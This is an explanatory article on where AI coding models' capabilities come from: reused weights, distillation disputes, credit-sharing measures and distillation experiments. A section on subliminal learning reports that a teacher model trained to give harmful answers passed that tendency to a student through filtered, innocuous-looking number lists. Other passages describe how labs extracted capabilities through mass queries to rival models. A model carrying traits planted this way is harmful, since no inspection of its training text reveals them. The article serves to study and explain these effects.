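# Tracing where an AI model's capabilities came from: distillation, reused weights and departing staff

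## What it means for an AI capability to come from somewhere

An AI model's capabilities are the things it can do reliably, such as fixing faults in software, and developers measure them with tests. Some of those capabilities may come from another company's work. The company that sells the model may have started with another company's finished model and trained it further, trained its own model on text generated by a rival's model (called distillation), or employed people who gained their expertise at another company. US firms have accused Chinese firms of distilling their models. Prominent US developers also now build products on Chinese models, as Hsiao (2026) noted in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Researchers trace the origins of capabilities by comparing models, companies search their own access records for signs of copying, and some disputes end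 up in court.

Composer 2 is a programming model that Cursor, a US maker of AI coding software, released in March 2026. Users soon spotted references in it to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in turn accuses Moonshot of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 3.4 million exchanges (each a request to a model and its response), according to the newsletter Interconnects. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar allegation in September 2026. Cursor's staff also moved to SpaceX, which completed its purchase of the company in August (Cursor, 2026). A month earlier, SpaceX's AI arm had released Grok 4.5,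 the first model it trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026).

Composer 2 contains Moonshot's work, which may have drawn on some of Claude's text, and people who made Composer 2 now help build Grok. If Composer 2 repairs a broken program, whose capability is that?

### How developers make a model, and where other people's work gets in

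A language model is a very long calculation whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Kimi K2.5 has about 1.04 trillion of them. The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer's software feeds the model a passage of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software then changes the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, pretrained its model Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video (*Inkling*, 2026).

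Fine-tuning continues from the weights that pretraining produced. Developers can train the model on worked examples, which changes the weights in the same small steps as pretraining but uses a much smaller and better collection of text. They can also use reinforcement learning, which doesn't give the model an answer to imitate. Instead, the developer sets a task, collects several attempts from the model, scores them, and shifts the weights so that attempts like the better ones become more likely. Cursor used both methods on Kimi K2.5, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor's engineers first ran more pretraining, mostly on code, then trained the model briefly on examples. They finished with a long stretch of reinforcement learning on coding tasks that imitated real sessions in Cursor's product.

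When a developer reuses weights, training starts from an earlier model's weights instead of random numbers, so the new model can do whatever the earlier one could from the first day of training. Developers call the earlier model a "base", which can make it sound more primitive than it is. Cognition, another US maker of coding software, trained its model SWE-2 from Kimi K3, which Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes as having "already undergone extensive RL for agentic coding". In other words, Moonshot had already trained K3 for the job Cognition wanted it to do.

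Borrowed outputs mostly come in among the worked examples. The word distillation originally meant something narrower, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015. In their method the student (the model in training) tries to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities. If the teacher gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%, the student receives both figures, and training reduces the sum

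−Σ p(w) log q(w),

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for each token w and q(w) is the student's. A company that rents out a model over the internet usually shows its customers only the token that the model picked. The student then trains on −log q(w) for that one token. Averaged over enough text the two come to the same thing, so plain text does carry the teacher's preferences, only more noisily and at the cost of many more requests.

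A model's outputs can also contribute indirectly. Anthropic's complaint against DeepSeek, another Chinese company, includes tasks in which Claude graded answers against a list of criteria, which would let Claude serve as the scorer in reinforcement learning. A student model could then get some of its capability from Claude without training on any text Claude wrote. But the student has to produce its own attempts in reinforcement learning, and Interconnects argues that this has made distillation harder, because the best models now depend on so much reinforcement learning.

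People shape a model's capabilities through the choices they make at every stage of its development. Some of these choices are small but expensive to discover. While training Composer 2, Cursor's engineers stored many numbers in very short formats to save time. With one format, a fast approximate method of division made the training collapse after roughly a hundred steps, though the fast method had never caused trouble with another format. Cursor published this finding, but even if it hadn't, an engineer who saw the problem firsthand could take that knowledge to their next employer, along with much that nobody has written down.

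Capabilities can also come from published papers, which requires neither copying a model nor hiring its developers. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, shows how these channels combine. The company says "we trained from scratch", which may well be accurate about the weights but does not mean that it took nothing from others. Citing the Financial Times, Dong (2026) reported in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型* that the design draws on DeepSeek's V3 model and that the company used data generated by Kimi K2.5 in the later stages of training. The company's founder, Mira Murati, had been OpenAI's chief technology officer.

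Developers can also combine reused weights with training on model outputs. Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes a family of models that began as Meta's Llama 3 and then went through distillation, more pretraining, training on examples and reinforcement learning.

### Descent, contribution and entitlement

Arguments about cases like these tend to run together questions that have different answers and need different evidence.

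One model descends from another if something passed from the earlier model into the later one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines descent for weights. It counts a model f as a source of a model g if someone obtained g from f "through lighter customizations", such as fine-tuning, storing the weights in a coarser format, or changing the architecture. This definition works for most models that people share online, but the word "lighter" fits Composer 2 poorly. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much. Still, Composer 2 plainly descends from Kimi K2.5, and would even if the ratio were ten to one. Descent by outputs needs a separate definition, because a student model can start from unrelated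 weights.

Contribution is how much of the capability causally depends on what was passed on. Robinson's figure of a quarter is a poor measure of this because it counts computing, which is an input, while a capability is a result. A developer can use a great deal of computing for a small improvement.

Entitlement is about whether the developer was allowed to take the capability. Moonshot, which owns the weights behind Composer 2, congratulated Cursor in a statement and described its access to the model as "part of an authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models (reproduced in Willison, 2026). In other cases, the answer depends on contracts and on legal rules that differ between countries.

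How much a model owes to another and whether anyone did wrong are separate questions, and evidence about one does not settle the other. Composer 2 owes a lot to Moonshot, and Moonshot is content with that. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic counted a little over 150,000 exchanges and calls them a violation of its terms, yet Interconnects expects them to have a negligible effect on any DeepSeek model. If both are right, DeepSeek broke the terms but its models gained almost nothing from it.

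### What "how much" could mean

Contribution is the hardest of these to pin down, and not only because the data are missing. Take the figures that Cursor published for its base and for the finished model:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, as Cursor measured it | Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot reported it | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

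Cursor's training added 25 points on CursorBench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it added either nine points or less than one, depending on whose measurement of the base model is used. The gain is largest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions and which most resembles the training. Cursor reasonably defends using this test on the grounds that public tests leak into training data and have smaller, tidier tasks than real work. But how much of Composer 2's coding ability came from Moonshot can only be answered for a specific test.

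A deeper objection to subtracting one score from another rests on the view, held by some researchers, that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more often the solutions it could already find. On that view, the capability was already in Moonshot's weights and Cursor only brought it out. One way to check is to give the model several tries at each problem and count a success if any of them works. If training only improves how the model chooses, the average score should rise while the best-of-several score stays flat. Cursor's team found that both rose during reinforcement learning, and concluded that training had widened the range of problems the model could solve. This is decent evidence, though a base model that fails in a fixed number of tries might succeed with more. The objection is also much weaker if a capability means doing something *reliably*. By that definition, a model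 that repairs a fault once in fifty attempts does not have the capability, and whoever raises that to forty-five in fifty has supplied most of what a customer pays for.

Even if everyone agrees on the test, there are at least three reasonable ways to divide the credit, and they can give different answers. Suppose a developer has a base model that scores 20. Training it on the developer's own data raises the score to 50, training it on a teacher model's outputs instead raises it to 60, and training it on both raises it to 70.

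The teacher's measured contribution depends on whether the teacher is removed from the finished model or added to the bare base. Removing it lowers the score from 70 to 50, a contribution of 20 points. Adding it raises the score from 20 to 60, a contribution of 40 points. The results differ because the developer's own data would have supplied some of what the teacher's outputs supply.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a coalition's winnings, is a compromise. It averages what a source adds across every order in which the sources could be added. Here there are only two orders. The teacher adds 40 if it comes first and 20 if it comes last, so its Shapley value is 30.

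| | By removal | Alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's outputs | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Developer's own data | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Sum | 30 | 70 | 50 |

The whole gain over the base is 50 points. The shares measured by removing each source add up to only 30, and the shares measured by using each source alone add up to 70. Only the Shapley values add up to 50, which is the main reason for using them. In their 2019 paper *Data Shapley*, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied the same idea to training data, valuing each example by what it adds to the finished model. An exact calculation needs a training run for every combination of sources, so two sources take four runs and ten take 1,024. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimated the values by sampling orders in which the examples could be added. For a model on the scale of Composer 2, even four full runs would take a great deal of compute.

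Sources can also complement each other rather than overlap. If the invented scores were instead 25 with the developer's data alone, 30 with the teacher alone and still 70 with both, removing the teacher would lower the score by 45 points, but using the teacher alone would raise the starting score by only 10. This is plausible. Interconnects notes that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student worse, and that fitting them into a training process is itself a research problem. A lab with skilled staff may get a great deal from text that would be nearly useless to a beginner.

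The result also depends on what one counts as a source. The first version of the example took the base as given and assigned it no share. If the base is counted too, and we assume the score without it is 0 because the other material is too little to train anything, the Shapley values, now averaged over six orders, are about 48 points for the base, 13 for the teacher and 8 for the developer's own data. The teacher's share drops from 30 to 13 because a third source is counted, even though the training runs are the same. Someone who wants the teacher's role to look small therefore has an incentive to insist on counting the base, and also the staff and the electricity.

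The right measure depends on why one is asking. If a provider wants to know what blocking a rival would have prevented, the relevant measure is removal. If the worry is that a newcomer with little of its own could buy its way to a dangerous capability, what the source adds alone is closer to the right measure. The Shapley value suits dividing money or credit among parties with a claim to it. Unless it names the measure, a statement that distillation "accounts for" half of a model's ability could mean any of the three, and they can differ by a factor of two even when every measurement is perfect.

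The model that developers start from does not determine how capable the resulting model will be. Cognition trained both SWE-2 and its successor by reinforcement learning on the same model, Kimi K3. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports that SWE-2 scores 24.1 and the successor 41.3 on FrontierCode 2.0, a test Cognition designed. The 17-point difference comes from what Cognition did differently.

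### Capabilities that would have arrived anyway

Measuring a source's contribution by removing it leaves open what happens after the source has gone. In the invented example, the developer lost 20 points and did nothing. A real developer would react, perhaps by collecting more data or finding another teacher. Suppose two rival teachers would each raise the base model's score from 20 to 60, and using both gives no more than using one. Removing either one leaves the score at 60, so by this measure each contributed nothing, even though the score would be 20 with neither. The Shapley value gives them 20 points each. Widespread skills probably work in a similar way. Interconnects remarks that many models can now be used to distil mathematics, whereas early in 2026 one version of Claude stood out for working through long tasks on a computer.

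Often the source of a capability saved the developer some months, and the developer would have reached the same point later without it. Cognition's models are an unusually clear example. In July 2026 the company released SWE-1.7, which it had trained from Kimi K2.7. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) reported in *SWE-1.7* that this training raised the score on FrontierCode 1.1 from 30.1 to 42.3. Two months later Cognition published results for Kimi K3, which scored 44.2 without any of Cognition's training. If Cognition had done nothing in the meantime, it could have had a slightly better model by September by downloading one. The 12-point gain gave it a better model in July, but by September the only remaining benefit on that test was what its engineers had learned. They went on to add another six points to K3.

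Waiting for a later model does not always yield the same capability, though. Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 scores higher than SWE-2.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.1, 59.7 to 50.0, but lower on FrontierCode 2.0, 19.9 to 41.3. Whether a capability would have arrived anyway therefore has to be determined separately for each one.

The months a lab saves by imitating a competitor can matter more than the benchmark points it gains. A company that loses customers to an imitator loses them during those months, and a government that restricts exports to keep a lead is trying to delay its rivals. But we can only guess how much longer the imitator would have taken on its own. Interconnects doubts that distillation's effect will be easy to measure as a time gap between Chinese and US models, and this seems right, since the same labs were also improving for other reasons.

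### Chains

The models a capability comes from have sources of their own. Qiu and colleagues collected 455 small models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and kept only those with an explicit record of derivation. Of the 377 derived models, 118 had at least two ancestors in a line, and 13 had three. Those chains include only reused weights, but other chains are mixed. Cursor trained Composer 2 from Moonshot's weights, which drew on Claude's outputs if Anthropic is right, and Claude was itself pretrained on text written by millions of people.

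Shares of a capability can't simply be multiplied along a chain of models. If Claude supplied a tenth of what Kimi can do, and Kimi supplied half of what Composer 2 can do, it doesn't follow that Claude supplied a twentieth of what Composer 2 can do. Cursor's training may have replaced exactly the habits that came from Claude, leaving Claude's contribution close to zero. Or those habits may be why Cursor chose Kimi K2.5. Cursor compared several candidates before choosing a base model, so it might have built Composer 2 on a different one if Kimi had been weaker. Anthropic's figures, as Interconnects quotes them, also don't establish which Kimi model the exchanges were used to train.

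A chain also has no natural beginning. Every capability of a language model can be traced back to people who wrote things down, most of whom no AI company has paid or asked for permission. Companies that complain of distillation usually start the chain at their own model, and their critics usually start it earlier. The evidence doesn't settle where to start, so someone has to choose, and the choice decides much of the answer, just as adding the base to the list did in the invented example.

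A capability can also travel by more than one route, first through reused weights and then through staff. The Cursor engineers who now work on Grok learned part of what they know by training models built on Moonshot's weights. If Grok writes better code because of them, something has passed from Moonshot to SpaceX, but comparing the two companies' models might not reveal it.

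## Experiments on what a model gains from another model's outputs

Only Moonshot could retrain Kimi K2.5 without the text Moonshot allegedly took from Claude, and it has little reason to. Researchers can make an equivalent comparison with their own models. They take two copies of a student model, train one on a teacher model's outputs, train the other differently or not at all, and give both the same test. The results vary a great deal depending on whether the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities, its final answers, or the reasoning behind those answers.

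### From full probabilities to plain text

A network that sorts images or picks tokens first computes a score for every possible answer. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score for answer i, and T is the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean raised the temperature because a good teacher usually gives the right answer nearly all the probability, which leaves little else for a student to learn from. Suppose a teacher gives a handwritten 2 scores of 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7". At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%. At T = 5 they are 68%, 21% and 11%, so the student can learn that this particular 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. The student trains at the same high temperature and is then used at T = 1.

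Hinton and colleagues tried this on a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after the researchers adjusted one parameter that had made it answer "3" too rarely. They chose the adjustment by looking at the test results, so the second figure is somewhat inflated. But the smaller network had never seen a 3, so it could only have learned what one looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits.

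Rival companies usually see only the teacher's text, so they can't use this method. Besides the noise, training on text has the weakness that the student is trained only to continue text the teacher wrote. When it later writes by itself, it may make an early mistake that the teacher would not have made, and then it has to continue from a kind of text that its training never covered.

On-policy distillation removes this weakness by letting the student write. The teacher then computes its own probabilities at every point in the student's attempt, and training reduces

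Σ q(w) log( q(w) / p(w) ),

where q(w) is the student's probability for each token w and p(w) the teacher's. The sum is zero where the two agree. It is large where the student favours a token to which the teacher gives almost no probability. Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but it typically gives one score to a whole attempt, while here the student gets a correction at every token.

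Alibaba's Qwen team measured the difference in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), using a student with 8 billion weights and larger Qwen3 models as teachers. After training on the teachers' text (the off-policy method), the student solved 55.0% of AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a US mathematics competition. The team then continued from that point in two ways. On-policy distillation raised the score to 74.4% in 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning raised it to 67.6% in 17,920 hours. On-policy distillation therefore took about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning did. Its gain of 19 points came on top of the training on text, so the result doesn't show that it could have replaced that training. People often quote the result as a gain of 19 points at a tenth of the compute, which mixes the two comparisons.

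The method suits a company that owns both models, as is the case in most distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of illicit distillation, notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. An outsider can approximate on-policy distillation by having the teacher grade the student's attempts. In 2025, Microsoft researchers described another way that needs only the teacher's text. They trained an extra network to tell the student's answers from the teacher's and rewarded the student when that network failed.

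### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In the spring of 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, most of it conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online. Crowd workers compared answers from ChatGPT and an imitation model without knowing which model wrote them, and rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general exam questions, the imitation models did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes did worse.

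The two findings are consistent because the imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. The base model wrote a list in only 13% of the cases where ChatGPT wrote one, and this rose to 81% after training on the most imitation data. A second answer from ChatGPT matched the first in 83% of cases, so there was hardly any style left to copy. One imitator's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was entirely wrong, which a crowd worker who doesn't know the subject can't easily catch.

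The researchers also tried something narrower. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, modelled on a test called Natural Questions, and trained the same base models on those alone:

| Training data | 7-billion model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted questions | 22 | 27 |

The targeted set raised the larger model's score by 7 points, closing most of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT, which scored 31. The broad set lowered the larger model's score by 5 points, despite being much bigger. The choice of requests therefore matters a great deal in distillation. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, explains that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask the teacher and how often.

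Gudibande and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that a model gets its capabilities from pretraining and that fine-tuning only trains it to bring out what it already knows. They warned that imitating a better-informed teacher could do harm, because a student that learns to state facts it doesn't know is learning to guess. They advised developers of open models to build better base models, since moving to a larger base improved the scores far more than adding imitation data did.

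This was a fair conclusion to draw from experiments with weak student models and mostly short answers. The researchers noted that they hadn't used ChatGPT for reinforcement learning, and that cleverer data collection might work better. They did not foresee that the teacher models would change.

### Reasoning traces

An answer from ChatGPT in 2023 contained a result and perhaps a few lines of explanation. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, first write a long trace in which they try an approach, check it, and often drop it for another. Training a student model on such a trace gives it an example of every step, including how to notice a mistake and recover from it.

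DeepSeek published the best-known comparison in January 2025, in the technical report on its reasoning model R1. (Whether R1 itself drew on OpenAI's outputs is a separate dispute.) DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight base model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family in two ways. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, without a teacher, and scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The other was fine-tuned, without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1, roughly three quarters of them reasoning traces, and scored 72.6%.

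Not all of the 26-point gap can be credited to R1, because the comparison is with one particular attempt at reinforcement learning, and others soon did better. Within months, researchers at ByteDance and their collaborators took the same base model to 50% with half as many steps, and then to about 60% with another method, both without a teacher. The second result closes about half the gap. The teacher may account for the rest, or further improvements in reinforcement learning might close it too.

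DeepSeek's team added that distillation is an economical way to improve a small model, but that surpassing the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Gudibande and colleagues had also treated the teacher's ability as a rough ceiling for the student. The ceiling isn't firm, though. According to Interconnects, a version of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and much of that lead came from good distillation from unfinished versions of Opus.

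The teacher's reasoning matters as well as its answers. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, researchers gave three reasoning models the same large set of questions, kept only the responses they could verify as correct, and trained a separate student on each model's traces. The student trained on AM-Thinking-v1's traces did best on every test, scoring 84.3% on AIME 2024. Since all the teachers' answers were correct, the difference has to come from the reasoning that led to them.

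The choice of student model matters just as much. *When Better Reasoning Traces Hurt*, a blog post about one person's experiments, describes a change to a set of traces that lowered the mathematics score of a model with half a billion weights but raised the score of a 3-billion model, and raised a 7-billion model's score by more. One person's results on small models are weak evidence, but they agree with the wider experience that a teacher's text can make a student worse. Estimating how much a set of stolen traces helped requires knowing which model was trained on them.

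### How much a summary holds back

OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' reasoning traces and show customers a summary, because the traces make good training material. Both companies have tested how much this limits what a student model can learn.

Anthropic's test accompanied its 2026 post on countermeasures, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*. According to Xu's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on a Chinese financial news site, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software. A student trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%. SWE-bench Verified is no longer a reliable measure, partly because models have seen some of its problems in training, so neither score is good evidence of how capable the student is. The 8.6-point gap is more useful, because earlier exposure to the problems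 should affect both students. The gap measures only the effect of what the summaries leave out, and not what the student learned from the summaries, which also came from Claude.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a similar test with an important addition. A model from OpenAI's Astra series worked through tasks in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy of the student trained on summaries of its reasoning and another on the full traces. OpenAI then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning, as a real imitator probably would. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the scores on two tests of finding and exploiting software flaws:

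| Test and condition | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6 | 38.4 |

In these rows, each student could use up to about 520,000 tokens of reasoning. When OpenAI cut this limit to about 16,000, full traces had less of an advantage over summaries. On ExploitBench the order reversed after reinforcement learning, where the student given summaries scored 18.0 and the one given full traces scored 13.6. Perhaps the student given full traces had learned to reason at greater length than the new limit allowed.

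Reinforcement learning raised the SEC-bench Pro score of the student trained on summaries from almost zero to 30.6, well above what training on full traces alone had achieved. The results before that stage would have suggested that summaries are nearly useless to an imitator.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that approximate traces can improve reasoning as much as the full hidden ones once the imitator adds reinforcement learning. OpenAI's results partly conflict with this, since a gap of 8 to 10 points remained in its student models. But OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial reason to find that hiding traces works.

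An imitator can get approximate reasoning traces by asking for them. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. *When Internalization Fails* (2026) compares shorter substitutes for a full trace and finds that the text a teacher writes after it has finished reasoning makes better training material than a summary of the same length. That text is the answer itself, so customers receive it even when the reasoning is hidden.

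### Teaching a skill or bringing it out

In early 2025 several groups reported that a student model needs remarkably few traces. The best-known of these experiments suggests that the number of outputs an imitator can obtain may matter very little, although the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as one of the factors that determine what the student can do.

In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected about 59,000 questions, with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models, and picked 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on these for 26 minutes, using 16 processors. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% (8 problems) to 50.0% (15 problems). Training on all 59,000 traces instead gave 53.3%, or one more problem. The researchers also raised the score of the model trained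 on 1,000 traces from 15 problems to 17 without further training. Their software added the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue.

Qwen2.5 probably learned the mathematics in pretraining, since 26 minutes seems too short to teach a model that much. The traces probably taught it to work at length and check its work. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to learning a new skill.

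Two other experiments from the same year support this reading. In *LIMO*, Yixin Ye and colleagues trained two Qwen models of equal size but different generations on the same 817 examples. The newer one reached nearly 60% on AIME 2024 and the older one about 10%, so most of the difference must have come from what Alibaba had done to the newer model beforehand. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Dacheng Li and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model on traces that ended in wrong answers. It scored only 3.2 points lower than when trained on correct ones, so it probably wasn't learning the solutions themselves. Deleting or shuffling the steps in the traces lowered its score much more.

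The best evidence on the other side comes from giving models many tries at each problem. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues tested models trained with reinforcement learning this way. The trained models beat their base models with one try, but with enough tries the base models caught up and often overtook them, as one would expect if the training only made existing solutions more frequent. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, however, stayed ahead of its base model even with many tries, and the researchers concluded that distillation can add ways of reasoning that the base model didn't have.

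The Qwen3 experiment provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. With 64 tries per problem, the student solved 90.0% of AIME 2024 before further training, 90.0% after reinforcement learning, and 93.3% after on-policy distillation, a gain of one problem out of 30.

These results conflict less than they seem. A thousand traces mostly bring out abilities that a strong base model already has, while the hundreds of thousands that DeepSeek used probably add something as well. Mathematics also suits elicitation because pretraining data contain so much of it. They contain far fewer records of someone working for hours on a computer, so a student is more likely to acquire the skills for such work from its teacher. The experiments with small sets of traces relied heavily on Qwen2.5 and mathematics, so they can't rule this out.

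The two readings imply different origins for the s1 model's mathematical ability. If Gemini's traces only brought out what Qwen2.5 could already do, the ability came from Alibaba. Leaving Gemini out would then have made little difference in the long run, even though adding its traces nearly doubled the score, because another teacher would have worked and reinforcement learning might have too. If the traces taught something new, that capability came from Google, and the s1 model would have lacked it at least until it was trained on another source.

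A teacher still contributes when its outputs elicit a capability the base model already had, because a capability has to be reliable and Gemini's traces supplied some of that reliability. The base model may also have learned the capability from an earlier teacher, so its developer didn't necessarily produce it alone. Alibaba has said that it used earlier Qwen models to write some of Qwen2.5's pretraining data, and the public web has contained a good deal of ChatGPT's writing since 2022.

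### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found a case where a student learned something that its training text did not contain, contrary to the assumption behind all the experiments so far. They called this subliminal learning.

Researchers told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They filtered out every response that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining responses and asked it, in many different wordings, for its favourite animal. The copy chose the owl about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards. Training on numbers from a model that hadn't been told it loved owls had no such effect.

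A more worrying trait also passed from teacher to student. The researchers used a teacher that gave harmful answers because it had been trained on insecure code, and they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with almost none for students of normal teachers.

According to Anthropic's summary, the effect appears only when teacher and student share a base model. Training a Qwen model on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher did not make it prefer owls. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the numbers contain a hidden message about owls that any reader could in principle decode.

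A theorem in the paper explains why the shared start matters. Suppose two networks begin with identical weights. One becomes the teacher by taking a small training step, say towards owls. That step slightly shifts all of its outputs, including those on inputs that have nothing to do with owls. The other network then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs whatever. The theorem states that

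Δ_student · Δ_teacher ≥ 0,

where each Δ is the list of changes that the step makes to the weights. In other words, the student's step can't lead away from the teacher's. With identical weights, the direction that produced the shifts in the teacher also reproduces them in the student, so imitation pulls the student along it. In a network with different weights, the same shifts correspond to some other direction, which need not have anything to do with owls.

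The theorem covers a single small step with access to the teacher's full outputs, and it doesn't predict how far the student will move. A real student takes many steps on text alone. The owl experiments show that the effect can still occur under those conditions, but not that it always will.

Later in 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues looked for the conditions that produce the effect in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*. They reproduced it and traced it to a small number of tokens, the rare points where a teacher with a different favourite animal would have written something else. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. A company that mixes outputs from several teachers and rewrites its prompts may well remove the effect unknowingly.

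The main experiments transferred a preference or a tendency to misbehave, neither of which is a capability in the sense of a tested skill. But a small experiment with handwritten digits showed that a capability can also pass this way, at least in a tiny network. A student network learned to match its teacher on images of pure noise, using only extra outputs that had no meaning. It then recognised more than half of real test digits, compared with the tenth expected from guessing.

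Subliminal learning probably matters little for distillation between rivals. As far as anyone knows, Claude and Kimi did not start from the same weights, so Kimi should pick up from Claude's text only traits that are visible in it. Subliminal learning matters more for models like Composer 2, which began as a copy of Kimi K2.5. If a developer further trains such a model on outputs from its base model's family, it could pick up traits that no inspection of the training text would find.

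Because the transfer of traits depends on a shared start, it can also be a clue about descent. Among the pairs of different models that Cloud and colleagues tried, traits passed reliably between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. An OpenAI developer told the researchers that these two had started from the same weights.

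## Comparing weights to find a reused model

When two models' weights are public, researchers can check more directly whether the models share an origin by comparing those weights. When done well, this comparison is very reliable, and researchers know its error rate in advance. But people have accused companies of copying based on similarity scores that unrelated models can also reach.

### Why a copied model stays recognisable

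Fine-tuning usually takes far fewer steps than pretraining, and each example changes the weights only slightly because the model already handles most of the new examples fairly well. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of ways to combine fine-tuned models, treats all of a model's weights as the coordinates of a single point. The original model was 1,427.2 units from zero, and fine-tuning moved it by 6.34 units, or about 0.4% of that distance. A model equally far from zero but with unrelated weights would be about 2,000 units from the original (1,427.2 × √2).

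Nearly all the weights inside the network changed, though. In the three layers the researchers checked, only 6 or 7% of the weights stayed exactly the same. Among the embeddings, the weights that represent individual tokens, 81% were unchanged, presumably because most tokens rarely came up in the new data. Searching the layers for exact copies would therefore turn up few matches, but measuring how close the weights are would immediately show that the models are related.

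Two models trained separately don't end up close in this way, even if they learn from the same data. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which computes one number from the layer's input. Before training, the units differ only in their random starting weights. If unit 5 in one model learns to respond to French text, the unit that does similar work in the other model could be anywhere in the layer, or the other model may divide the work differently. A layer of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model has 11,008 hidden units, and a programmer could rearrange them in any order without changing the model's answers.

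Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, checked this by training two models of the same design on the same data, with different random starts and the examples in a different order. At four points in training, the last after 18 billion tokens, they ran four tests for a shared start. The 16 p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93. A p-value here is the probability of a match at least as strong as the one observed if the models are unrelated. Only one value was below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce in 16 tests. The run was short, since full pretraining uses trillions of tokens, but the models showed no sign of growing more alike during it.

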